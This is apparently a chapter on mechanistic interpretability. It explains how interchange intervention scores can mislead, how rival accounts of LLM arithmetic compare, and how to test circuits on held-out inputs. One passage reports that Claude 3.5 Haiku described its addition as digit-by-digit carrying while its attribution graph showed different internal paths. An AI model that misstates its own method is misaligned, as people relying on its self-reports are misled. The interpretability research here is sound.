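If a researcher tests the `SubjectFirst` model by swapping activations and the network gives the predicted answer every time, the model's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports this score on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing about names or sentences.

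They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their causal model has a single variable for the order of the names, equivalent to `SubjectFirst`. For the alignment map, they trained a small reversible neural network instead of the rotation that distributed alignment search (DAS) would learn. The network converts an activation into new coordinates, the swap replaces half of them, and the network then runs in reverse to produce an activation that the language model can continue from. With this map, untrained language models of every size scored 100%.

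A flexible map can also hide real differences between layers. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a small network receives four objects and compares the first pair with the second. With a rotation, IIA for the two equality variables dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to change in earlier layers. With the flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. Even untrained versions of the network scored over 80%.

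### How the map can supply the algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that a map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be endless. All finite texts do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each variable its own and leave one spare in every layer.
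- The network solves the task.

They consider these conditions reasonable for real networks, and prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second if there is no rounding. The untrained Pythia models don't meet the last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the experiment shows that a map can succeed on them too.

Suppose the network that adds three digits computes *b* + *c* first, but according to the account, one layer holds *S* = *a* + *b*. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the predicted output is 9 + 3 = 12. Since every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input from the activation, put *a* + *b* in one coordinate and keep the input's identity in the others. The swap then combines *S* = 9 with (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can turn it into any unused activation that makes the network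 output 12. The sum 4 + 5 comes from the map, and the network may never compute it.

The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a map. In the four-object task, Sutter and colleagues also tested a causal model that stores only the identity of the first object. When the flexible map was trained on 1,000 examples, it memorized the swaps and reached an IIA of over 99% on them. With 1.28 million examples, it couldn't learn a rule that covered them all and never got above 55%, even on the examples used to train it.

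Testing on new inputs should therefore expose a memorized fit, but the result depends on what is new about them. The 100% scores came from new sentences that used names from the map's training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on new names, the flexible map failed on the untrained version but still scored 100% on the trained version, where a rotation also scored reasonably well.

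### Limiting the map to linear functions

The usual reply is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which have less room to invent an algorithm. One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this. Let *p*, *q* and *r* each say whether two objects are equal. These formulas always give the same answer:

$$(p \land q) \lor (q \land r) \qquad\qquad q \land (p \lor r)$$

The researchers trained one network to store the two bracketed values of the first formula, and another to store *q* and *p* ∨ *r*. They then tested both formulas on both networks.

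| Network trained to use | Map | IIA for the first formula | IIA for the second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula | Rotation | About 1.00 | About 0.75 |
| Second formula | Rotation | About 0.65 | About 1.00 |
| Either | Flexible | Close to 1.00 | Close to 1.00 |

Rotations identified the right formula from the second layer onwards, while the flexible map could not distinguish between the two formulas. But the training had placed the variables in fixed groups of neurons, where a rotation was bound to find them.

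In other networks, the restriction relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each variable occupies its own set of directions in activation space. A number stored as a point on a circle, as in the modular addition networks, fits this hypothesis because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. However, Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store information in ways no linear map can separate. A low score with a rotation may therefore mean that the variable is missing or that it is stored in a form the rotation cannot isolate. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage. For other cases, they know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

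Linear maps can also produce false positives. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that is −1 after "the man" and +1 after "the woman". Nothing reads from this neuron, so it can't affect the output. Another direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose its value is −0.4 for a singular subject and the model writes "are" whenever it is positive. A researcher now swaps along a line at 45° to both. Moving from the man to the woman adds 1 to each coordinate:

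$$(-1,\ -0.4) \;\to\; (0,\ 0.6)$$

The swap makes the model switch from "is" to "are", as if the model used the subject's gender to choose a plural verb. This happens because the swap has connected a direction that only differs between the inputs to another that controls the output.

This error is easy to catch because the model outputs "is" after both subjects without intervention. But ordinary runs would not expose a false account of how a model reaches the right answer. In real models, the researchers used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations and found such spurious features for verb agreement and two-digit addition.

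Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, relate the choice of map to an old problem in philosophy. If a physical system carries out a computation whenever some mapping matches their states, almost any system may count as carrying it out. In one of their examples, a circuit takes four bits and stores in *D₁* whether the first two match. It computes from all four bits whether the two pairs give the same result, meaning both match or both differ, and stores the answer in *D₂* as its output. A new variable *B₂*, defined as true when *D₁* and *D₂* agree, is true exactly when the last two bits match. With *D₁* and *B₂* as the intermediate variables, the same circuit can be described as comparing each pair and then comparing the results. But changing *B₂* alone means changing *D₂* in a way that depends on *D₁*, and someone has to decide whether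 that counts as a single intervention.

They argue that such questions are best studied through generalization and prediction. The test with new names follows this approach, since a map that only memorized its training names has no basis for predicting what happens with others. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

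### When several accounts pass

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways of explaining a network. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit and then interpret it. This strategy produced 45,543 interpretations of the tiny XOR network. In "what-then-where", researchers start with an algorithm and look for a place in the network that fits it. Interchange interventions belong to the second strategy, which doesn't lead to a unique answer either.

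For the same XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms:

$$(A \lor B) \land \neg(A \land B) \qquad\qquad (A \land \neg B) \lor (\neg A \land B)$$

An exhaustive search over ways of assigning the intermediate values to groups of neurons found 159 assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including some for each algorithm. The search didn't train a map, so a flexible neural map can't be the cause of these perfect scores.

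The two algorithms predict different results for the same swap. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1). If a site holds *A* ∨ *B*, the swap makes it true and the output becomes 1. If it holds *A* ∧ ¬*B*, which is false for both inputs, the output stays at 0. No single site can pass both tests, so the algorithms must have passed at different sites. A perfect score shows the effect of changing those neurons, but not whether other neurons support a different explanation.

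The median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. These are toy networks, but Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

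Whether this matters depends on what the account is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation only has to support prediction and control. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. The comparison is weaker for the XOR accounts because they have only passed swap tests at their own sites. They may predict different results when a researcher ablates a neuron that only one of them includes, and that experiment could help to choose between them.

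Any surviving account is enough for prediction, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour by editing one site also needs to know whether another site can sustain it. A claim that a network uses one method instead of another needs evidence against the alternative, such as the lower scores of the rival accounts of Alpaca.

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an account without choosing one. They make variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, then test whether the activations of one network's variants differ systematically from those of the other's. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, average similarity on the Mary-and-John task was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two families. However, the method compares activations through linear transformations, so it also relies on an assumption about how networks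 store information.

### Sorting inputs by where the account holds

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an account is slightly wrong everywhere, or right for some inputs and wrong for others. Li and colleagues developed a way to tell which. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to read six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and decide whether this formula is true:

$$t_1 = t_3 \;\lor\; (t_0 \neq t_5 \,\land\, t_2 \neq t_4)$$

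The network was right 99.7% of the time. They started with a deliberately crude account, in which the only variable is the final answer. DAS found a site for it at the end of the input, as expected, but also an earlier site with an IIA of about 0.78. They examined the earlier site in four steps:

1. Keep only inputs that the network gets right.
2. Swap activations between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer.
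3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs.

The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether the bracketed part of the formula was true. The early site tracked only the other branch, $t_1 = t_3$. When the bracketed part is false, $t_1 = t_3$ determines the answer, so the site appears to hold the answer.

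The expected score for such a site is easy to calculate. The account predicts that the output will match the source's answer, but the network computes its output from the source's value for $t_1 = t_3$ and the base's bracket.

| Bracket in the base | Bracket in the source | Swaps that match the account |
|---|---|---|
| False | False | 100% |
| True | True | 100% |
| True | False | 50% |
| False | True | 50% |

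Each of the three conditions was true half the time. If they are independent, the bracketed expression is true for a quarter of inputs and the average score is 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A site with no effect would score about 0.53. A score near 0.8 can therefore come from a site that holds one branch perfectly and the other not at all.

Li and colleagues added the bracket as a variable and repeated the process. DAS located it almost perfectly at a later position and found a weaker match at an earlier one. Sorting traced the weaker match to $t_2 \neq t_4$. This recovered the structure of the whole formula. The result was also evidence against an equivalent formula, $(t_2 \neq t_4 \lor t_1 = t_3) \land (t_0 \neq t_5 \lor t_1 = t_3)$, which comparing outputs could not have ruled out. However, the researchers had designed the task themselves, and they note that accounts with several interacting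 variables may be much harder to sort.

The method also identified where a proposed explanation works well in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small Google model. The prompt contains ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled a particular container. The proposed explanation is that the model stores the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions, but the explanation worked well when the relevant sentence was one of the first three or the last. IIA was 90% on new inputs selected by a rule based on these positions, and 98% on those selected by a classifier that used the model's internal features.

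A high score within a group is uninformative when swaps within that group shouldn't change the answer. In the logic task, every input in the group with a true bracket has the answer "true", so no swap there should change it. Li and colleagues also looked for directions in Llama 3.1 8B that store the language people speak in a city. IIA was 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so directions with no effect would also score well. Li and colleagues rightly treat this result as a failure to isolate language.

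### How many swaps a score needs

An IIA figure is an estimate from a sample of swaps. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats it as the average over a stated population of inputs and a stated way of choosing interventions, and works out how precisely a sample measures it. For a margin of error ε and a probability δ of missing the true value, it is enough to test

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

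swaps. At 95% confidence, this gives 738 swaps for a margin of 5 percentage points and 18,445 for a margin of 1 point.

The formula requires independent swaps and a sample size fixed in advance. Li and colleagues' 512 prompts about containers make 261,632 ordered pairs, but each prompt appears in over a thousand of them, so the pairs provide much less information than that many independent swaps would. Researchers who watch the score and stop when it looks good also need a wider margin. With Asiaee's simplest correction for this, 738 swaps give a margin of about 11 points instead of 5.

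A more efficient method accounts for how much the results vary. Asiaee tested a simplified digit-recognition network that agreed with the original on 99% of swaps. This method needed 64 swaps to show that the true agreement rate was at least 90%, while the simpler method needed 1,141.

Researchers who search many sites and report the best one need still more swaps. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of sites. For 1,000 sites, a margin of 5 points then takes 2,120 swaps per site instead of 738. Researchers can also focus on swaps that seem likely to fail, but must then weight the results to recover the original average. In Asiaee's comparisons, plain random sampling typically needed the fewest swaps.

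The choice of interventions can matter far more than the margin. Agreement was 99% when each of the 256 units in the simplified network had a 10% chance of being swapped, but it fell to 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee therefore asks researchers to report the inputs, how they chose interventions, the exact score and a confidence range that allows for early stopping. They should also correct for the number of candidates tried or say that the range is optimistic.

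Running more swaps makes an interchange score more precise, but it does not correct a misleading test. The untrained Pythia models scored 100%, and even if a researcher ran enough swaps to establish that score to within a fraction of a point, the models would still not be using `SubjectFirst`.

### A checklist for reading an IIA figure

| Question | What a good report includes |
|---|---|
| Which swaps does the average cover? | The kinds of input, the way the researchers paired them, and the share of swaps that should change the answer |
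| What would a useless site score? | The result for a site with no effect, on the same pairs |
| Could the map supply the algorithm? | The type of map, and the result of the same search on a network with random weights |
| What was new in the test? | Names, numbers or formats that the map never saw in training |
| Which rival accounts failed? | Scores for rivals after an equally thorough search, on swaps where the predictions differ |
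| Where does the account fail? | Separate scores for different kinds of base and source, with any grouping rule tested on new inputs |
| Which inputs are missing? | The share of inputs that the researchers removed because the network got them wrong |
| How precise is the figure? | The number of independent swaps, the margin of error, the rule for stopping and the number of sites searched |

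## Describing a network that combines many partial rules

A network's output may be the sum of many partial rules, each of which is right for only some inputs. Decompilation can then fail because there is no single short procedure to extract. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) calls such a combination a bag of heuristics and argues that large language models do arithmetic this way. An account of such a network is a list of rules, but a long enough list can reproduce any behaviour, whether or not it explains it.

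### Finding the neurons behind the answers

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, mainly Meta's Llama3-8B. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300. The answer was also a single token, so the model had to produce all of it at once.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the "=" sign, where the MLP layers produce the answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed 20. Circuit faithfulness averaged 0.96 over the four operations and was lowest for multiplication, at 0.90.

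The researchers computed faithfulness from the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token, rather than from the logit difference. A faithfulness of 0.96 therefore does not mean that the circuit gives the right answer 96% of the time. For example, if this ratio is 0 when everything is ablated, a circuit that always gave the right answer a logit of 24 and a wrong answer a logit of 25 would score 0.96 while getting every prompt wrong.

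The researchers next looked inside the 16 later MLP layers, where a classifier could read the answer from the model's activations. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness. Two operations shared 54% of these neurons on average, so the researchers gave each operation its own circuit of 3,200 neurons.

### Matching neurons to rules

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many plots showed simple shapes, such as stripes or bands, which they sorted into five types of rule.

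| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the answer lies in an interval | The answer is between 150 and 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the answer leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Pattern | A number or the answer has certain digits | The answer's tens digit is 5 |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal | In subtraction, the neuron promotes "0" |
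| Several results (division only) | The answer is one of two to four values | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

A program matched neurons to rules. If a rule applied to *k* prompts, the program took the *k* prompts on which a neuron was most active and checked how many fitted the rule. For rules about the answer, it first multiplied the neuron's activation by how strongly the neuron promotes the right answer. An overlap of at least 60% counted as a match, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

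The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. A neuron that ranked subtraction prompts at random would overlap by about 9% with "the answer is between 150 and 180", because about 9% of the prompts have an answer in that range. It would overlap by about 50% with "the first number is even", so a weak preference for even numbers could be enough to pass. The program also tried many rules on each neuron, so each had many chances to match. The 91% would be easier to interpret alongside the share of unimportant neurons that pass the same test.

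### How the rules add up to 158

Leaving out rescaling and the rest of the network, the neurons give a candidate answer *r* the logit

$$\text{logit}(r) \approx \sum_n h_n(a,b)\,u_n(r)$$

where $h_n(a,b)$ is the activation of neuron *n* for the numbers *a* and *b*, and $u_n(r)$ is how much its output weights raise the logit of *r* per unit of activation.

For "226 − 68 =", one of these neurons is number 12439 in layer 24. It is strongly active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it promotes the numbers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call this a direct heuristic. A neuron that responds to 226 being even is usually an indirect heuristic, because later layers use its output, which doesn't promote particular answers.

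The table below shows how four direct rules could single out 158. The researchers found rules of these types, but the contributions are invented for illustration.

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 159 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The answer ends in 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The answer's tens digit is 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The answer leaves 2 on division by 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
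| Total | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

No rule needs to identify 158 by itself. Suppose the rest of the network favours 168 by 0.5. The model still answers 158, with a lead of 0.2. The range rule supports both numbers equally, so removing it leaves this lead unchanged, but removing the tens-digit rule changes the answer to 168.

### Removing rules and explaining failures

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules by setting all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and generally fell less on other prompts. The model kept most of its accuracy because other rules still supported the right answer, and because some neurons did not respond to every prompt that fitted their rule.

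In a second experiment, the researchers used a prompt's numbers and its correct answer to determine which rules applied, then removed the neurons that best matched those rules. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The labels therefore help identify which neurons a prompt depends on. But the comparison somewhat favors the labels, since a neuron whose rule doesn't apply will often be nearly inactive already, so zeroing it changes little. Removing equally active neurons that promote other answers would be a harder test.

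The researchers considered two explanations for wrong answers: too few rules might apply, or the rules might support the right answer too weakly. They compared 50 prompts the model answered correctly with 50 it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, which is evidence against the first explanation. The neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on those prompts, which supports the second. In the example above, cutting every contribution to 60% would reduce the rules' lead for 158 from 0.7 to 0.42, and the model would answer 168 even though all four rules still apply. But the measured difference was small, so the total alone is unlikely to predict which prompts the model gets wrong.

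Another limit is that the researchers searched for the circuit using only prompts the model answered correctly. This matters little for Llama3-8B, which got 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right. But Pythia-6.9B got only 4% of subtractions right, so its subtraction circuit may omit whatever produces its wrong answers.

### Rival accounts of addition

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* covers four operations. For addition alone, other researchers have proposed more orderly mechanisms.

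In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark model each number as a point on a helix made of a straight line and circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 places 8, 18 and 28 at the same point, so it records the last digit. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers being added, *a* and *b*, to the end of the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for *a* + *b*, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs to the important neurons with values calculated from fitted helices, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. But they could not isolate the step that combines *a* and *b*, and they acknowledge that this method, which they call the Clock, may be one of several the models use.

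*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) identified groups of neurons that control separate digits of a sum. Replacing the units group's activations during 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773 changed only the last digit of the answer, giving 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced the expected sum in 51% of cases for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. When the new units digits should also have caused a carry, the model still favoured the answer without one, so carrying probably happens elsewhere. The groups were large, averaging about 60% of the neurons in a layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues kept.

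Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. Together they give 95. When asked for its method, Claude wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph showed the same two paths. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a journal citation where the volume number and founding year implied a publication date of 1995. Replacing it with a feature for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

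| Account | Models | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | What single neurons respond to and promote |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | How the model stores numbers, and what each layer does with them |
| Digit groups | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Olmo 2 7B | Which digit of the answer a group of neurons controls |
| Two paths | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The features behind one answer |

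Much of the apparent disagreement comes from describing the network at different levels. A neuron that reads the period-10 circle and is active only near one point will look like a rule for, say, numbers ending in 8. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some heuristics are fragments of digit groups. In a small sample, they found a neuron for even answers in the units group and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. Claude's rough estimate may really differ from Llama's separate tens and hundreds, but that could simply mean that the two models work differently.

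The claims conflict over whether addition follows one procedure. The Clock handles every pair of numbers in the same way, whereas Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use no such algorithm. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so different models can't explain the disagreement, but different prompts might explain part of it. Pythia-6.9B got 77% of additions right in the helix study, which used numbers below 100 and added instructions to the prompt, but 30% in the study by Nikankin and colleagues.

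Ablating the neurons that respond to remainders on division by 3 or 7 would be a useful test. None of the four circles has a suitable period, so if the ablation seriously impaired addition, the helix account would be incomplete. If it had little effect, many of the rules in the bag could be different views of the same few circles.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Partial rules are easier to study in a task with fewer of them. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One way to answer is to convert both lengths to the same unit. Another is to compare the numbers and the units separately and combine the results. In base-10 logarithms, the two cues are

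$$\log_{10}110 - \log_{10}1.2 \approx 1.96 \qquad\qquad \log_{10}0.01 - \log_{10}1 = -2$$

The number cue favours 110 cm and the unit cue favours 1.2 m. Their sum is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer. Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, was almost always right when the sum was far from zero. For sums within 0.2 of zero, it was right 75% to 79% of the time.

Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogates, simple models that predict the language model's preference from chosen cues. They measured the preference as the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities. Each surrogate was a weighted sum of its cues, fitted to 20,000 comparisons of metric lengths and tested on 5,000 new ones. Its score, R², is the share of the variation in preferences that it predicts.

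| Cues in the surrogate | R², all comparisons | R², sums within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| The correct difference between the quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| The sizes of the number and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of the number and unit differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

Near a tie, knowing which side has the larger number and which has the larger unit predicts the model's preference far better than knowing the correct difference. Using weighted sums accounts for some of this gap, because the correct difference hardly varies near a tie. A large gap remained with small neural networks as surrogates, where the correct difference scored 0.356 and the number and unit differences scored 0.736.

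Signs alone can't explain how the model gets close comparisons right. Against 1.2 m, both 110 cm and 130 cm have the larger number and the smaller unit, so the surrogate predicts the same preference for both, even though 110 cm is shorter than 1.2 m and 130 cm is longer. Close comparisons can also involve a single unit, as with 1.1 m and 1.2 m, where the number cue is enough. Separate scores for same-unit and mixed-unit pairs would show how much of the 0.763 comes from distinguishing mixed-unit cases like 110 cm and 130 cm.

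The two signs were also not enough when the comparisons mixed metric and imperial lengths. Near a tie, their R² was −0.060, which is worse than always predicting the average preference. A much larger set of cues, including unit pairs and size thresholds, reached an R² of 0.636.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these cues internally by finding and swapping them with distributed alignment search. On matched pairs of prompts, interchange intervention accuracy was 0.891 for the number and unit differences, 0.808 for the two quantities on a common scale, 0.805 for the number difference with the separate units, and 0.777 for all four numbers and units separately. Untrained random rotations scored close to the chance level of 0.5.

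These swaps are good evidence that the model compares numbers and units separately, but they don't show that it combines them crudely. The causal model behind the 0.891 adds the exact differences, so it always gives the right answer. The evidence for crude cues comes from the surrogates. Swaps that produce near-ties could distinguish the two versions, because the exact sum and the signs often predict different answers there. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not rule out exact computation. Their account also applies only to immediate answers, since a Qwen3 model trained to reason step by step often wrote out the conversion.

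### Writing the list

A useful list states when each rule applies, what it promotes, how much weight it has and how many inputs it covers. The following entries are for subtraction with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative answers, a total of 45,451 prompts. The weights are the invented ones from the earlier example, but the coverage figures are exact.

| Condition | What the rule promotes | Weight | Coverage |
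|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is between 150 and 180 | 150 to 180 | 0.6 | 9.3% |
| The answer ends in 8 | Numbers ending in 8 | 0.5 | 9.8% |
| The answer's tens digit is 5 | Numbers with tens digit 5 | 0.4 | 9.7% |
| The answer leaves 2 on division by 3 | Numbers with the same remainder | 0.3 | 33.1% |
| The first number is even | Nothing directly, but later layers can use it | – | 50.2% |

A description of a real network should also list the neurons behind each rule and how often they respond when the rule's condition holds. A final row should give the combined contribution of components that match no rule. Without it, a reader can't tell whether the listed rules produce the answer or only adjust an answer produced by other components.

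An explanation of such a network needs to include the weights as well as the rules. Sasaki and colleagues define a heuristic as a cue that would sometimes give the wrong answer if used alone. Both the number difference and the unit difference meet this definition, yet adding them with equal weights gives the exact comparison. A list of rules without their weights therefore doesn't show whether the network uses a bag of heuristics or an exact algorithm.

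The list should also state the format of the prompts. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama-3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 65% in word problems and 97% in code. Many of the important neurons were the same in all three formats, but on average only 30.6% of these shared neurons matched exactly the same types of rule in all three. A shared neuron's rule types still overlapped more than chance would predict, with an average overlap of 0.75 between any two formats.

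When Llama-3-8B solved a problem in one format but not in symbols, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, while copying randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit. But these neurons help write the answer, so the copied activations may have already contained the answer. Copying them would then work even if the model had calculated the answer differently in each format.

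### When a list explains and when it only records

A list with a separate rule for each of the 45,451 subtraction prompts would reproduce every output without explaining any of them. The circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found is shorter than such a list, but it still has 3,200 neurons, or about one for every 14 prompts. As with modular addition, one line of code is enough for a high match accuracy, since `return a - b` would score 96%.

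Many of the rules also leave out a step. To check whether "the answer is between 150 and 180" applies to 226 − 68, a reader has to do the subtraction first. The rule describes when the neuron is active but not how the network works out from 226 and 68 that the answer is in that range. In Naganna and colleagues' counts for addition written in symbols, about 79% of the rule labels on Llama-3-8B's shared neurons refer to the answer rather than to the numbers in the prompt.

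The helix account could supply part of the missing step. Its straight line gives a number's rough size and its circles give remainders, and a neuron could compute from these whether its condition holds. A list that derived each condition from the stored numbers would explain more than a list that only named the conditions. It would still need to explain how the network combines the two numbers, a step Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate.

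A surrogate doesn't identify the mechanism either, because it is fitted only to the model's outputs. Interventions can show that the network uses the cues, as long as the causal model being tested combines them in the same way as the surrogate.

A list of rules is most informative where the model makes mistakes. `return a - b` can't predict any of the 4% of subtractions that Llama3-8B gets wrong. With measured weights, a researcher could add up the support for every candidate answer and predict which prompts will fail and which wrong number the model will give. In the invented example, the prediction would be 168. Nikankin and colleagues compared only the support for the right answer. They found that it tends to be weaker on failed prompts, but this comparison doesn't explain why the model gives a particular wrong answer.

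## Testing an account on inputs it was not built from

When a researcher uses a list of rules to predict that a model will answer "226 − 68 =" with 168, the prediction can support the rules only if the researcher writes it down before seeing the model's answer. The same applies to predictions from a diagram, a formula or a program. Yet Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers typically analyse a circuit only on the prompt format they used to find it.

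### A procedure for held-out prediction

1. Freeze the account, including its labels, weights and thresholds. If it has an alignment map, freeze that too, because a map trained on the new inputs could supply the answers.
2. Write the account so that someone else, or a program, can apply it without asking the author. It has to give an output for every input in the test, and "no answer" counts as a miss.
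3. Choose inputs that played no part in building the account. Some should resemble the old ones, and others should vary something the old ones held constant, such as how often each name occurs.
4. Set a baseline, which is the best forecast anyone could make without the account.
5. Record the forecasts, run the model, and score them against what the model outputs, whether or not that output is right.

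Step 3 is the hardest to do well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that researchers could use their understanding of a model to design such inputs, but adds that detecting failures of generalization is still a significant challenge.

The baseline matters most when the model is good at the task. GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of ordinary Mary-and-John sentences, so the rule "the model is right" forecasts 993 answers in 1,000 and misses all 7 errors. An overall score can rank a useful account below this baseline. Suppose an account flags 20 sentences as errors and is right about 5 of them:

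| Forecast | Correct answers forecast (of 993) | Errors forecast (of 7) | Total (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is right" | 993 | 0 | 993 |
| Account that flags 20 sentences | 978 | 5 | 983 |

The account finds most of the errors but has the lower total. Separate scores for correct answers and errors make the difference visible.

### Circuits that lose the model's errors

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored circuits in this way. If *y* is the right answer, $\hat{y}_M$ the model's answer and $\hat{y}_C$ the circuit's answer, the two scores are

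$$A_{\text{ok}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M = y) \qquad A_{\text{err}} = P(\hat{y}_C = \hat{y}_M \mid \hat{y}_M \neq y)$$

The first is correct agreement and the second is error agreement. On tasks with more than two possible answers, a circuit's error counts as error agreement only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer as the model.

Because GPT-2 small makes few mistakes, they generated 100,000 name sentences to collect 884 errors. They ran each circuit on all the errors and on 10,000 of the correct answers, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. One circuit was the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. The other three came from automated searches for circuits that matched the model's full output, including on its errors.

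| Circuit | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Correct agreement, equally close calls | Error agreement, equally close calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The 26 heads had a faithfulness of 0.956 in this experiment, yet they gave the right name in about 85% of the cases where the model gave the wrong one. With the model's right and wrong cases weighted by how often each occurs, the circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of sentences. A rule that always predicts the right name would agree with the model on 99.1%.

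The gap might arise because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and any small disturbance can then change which one wins. To test this, Zhang and colleagues paired errors with correct answers for which the model's lead was the same to within 0.1 logits, and found partners for 805 of the 884 errors. The last two columns show the results. Agreement on correct answers fell, most of all for EAP-IG, but a large gap between correct answers and errors remained for every circuit.

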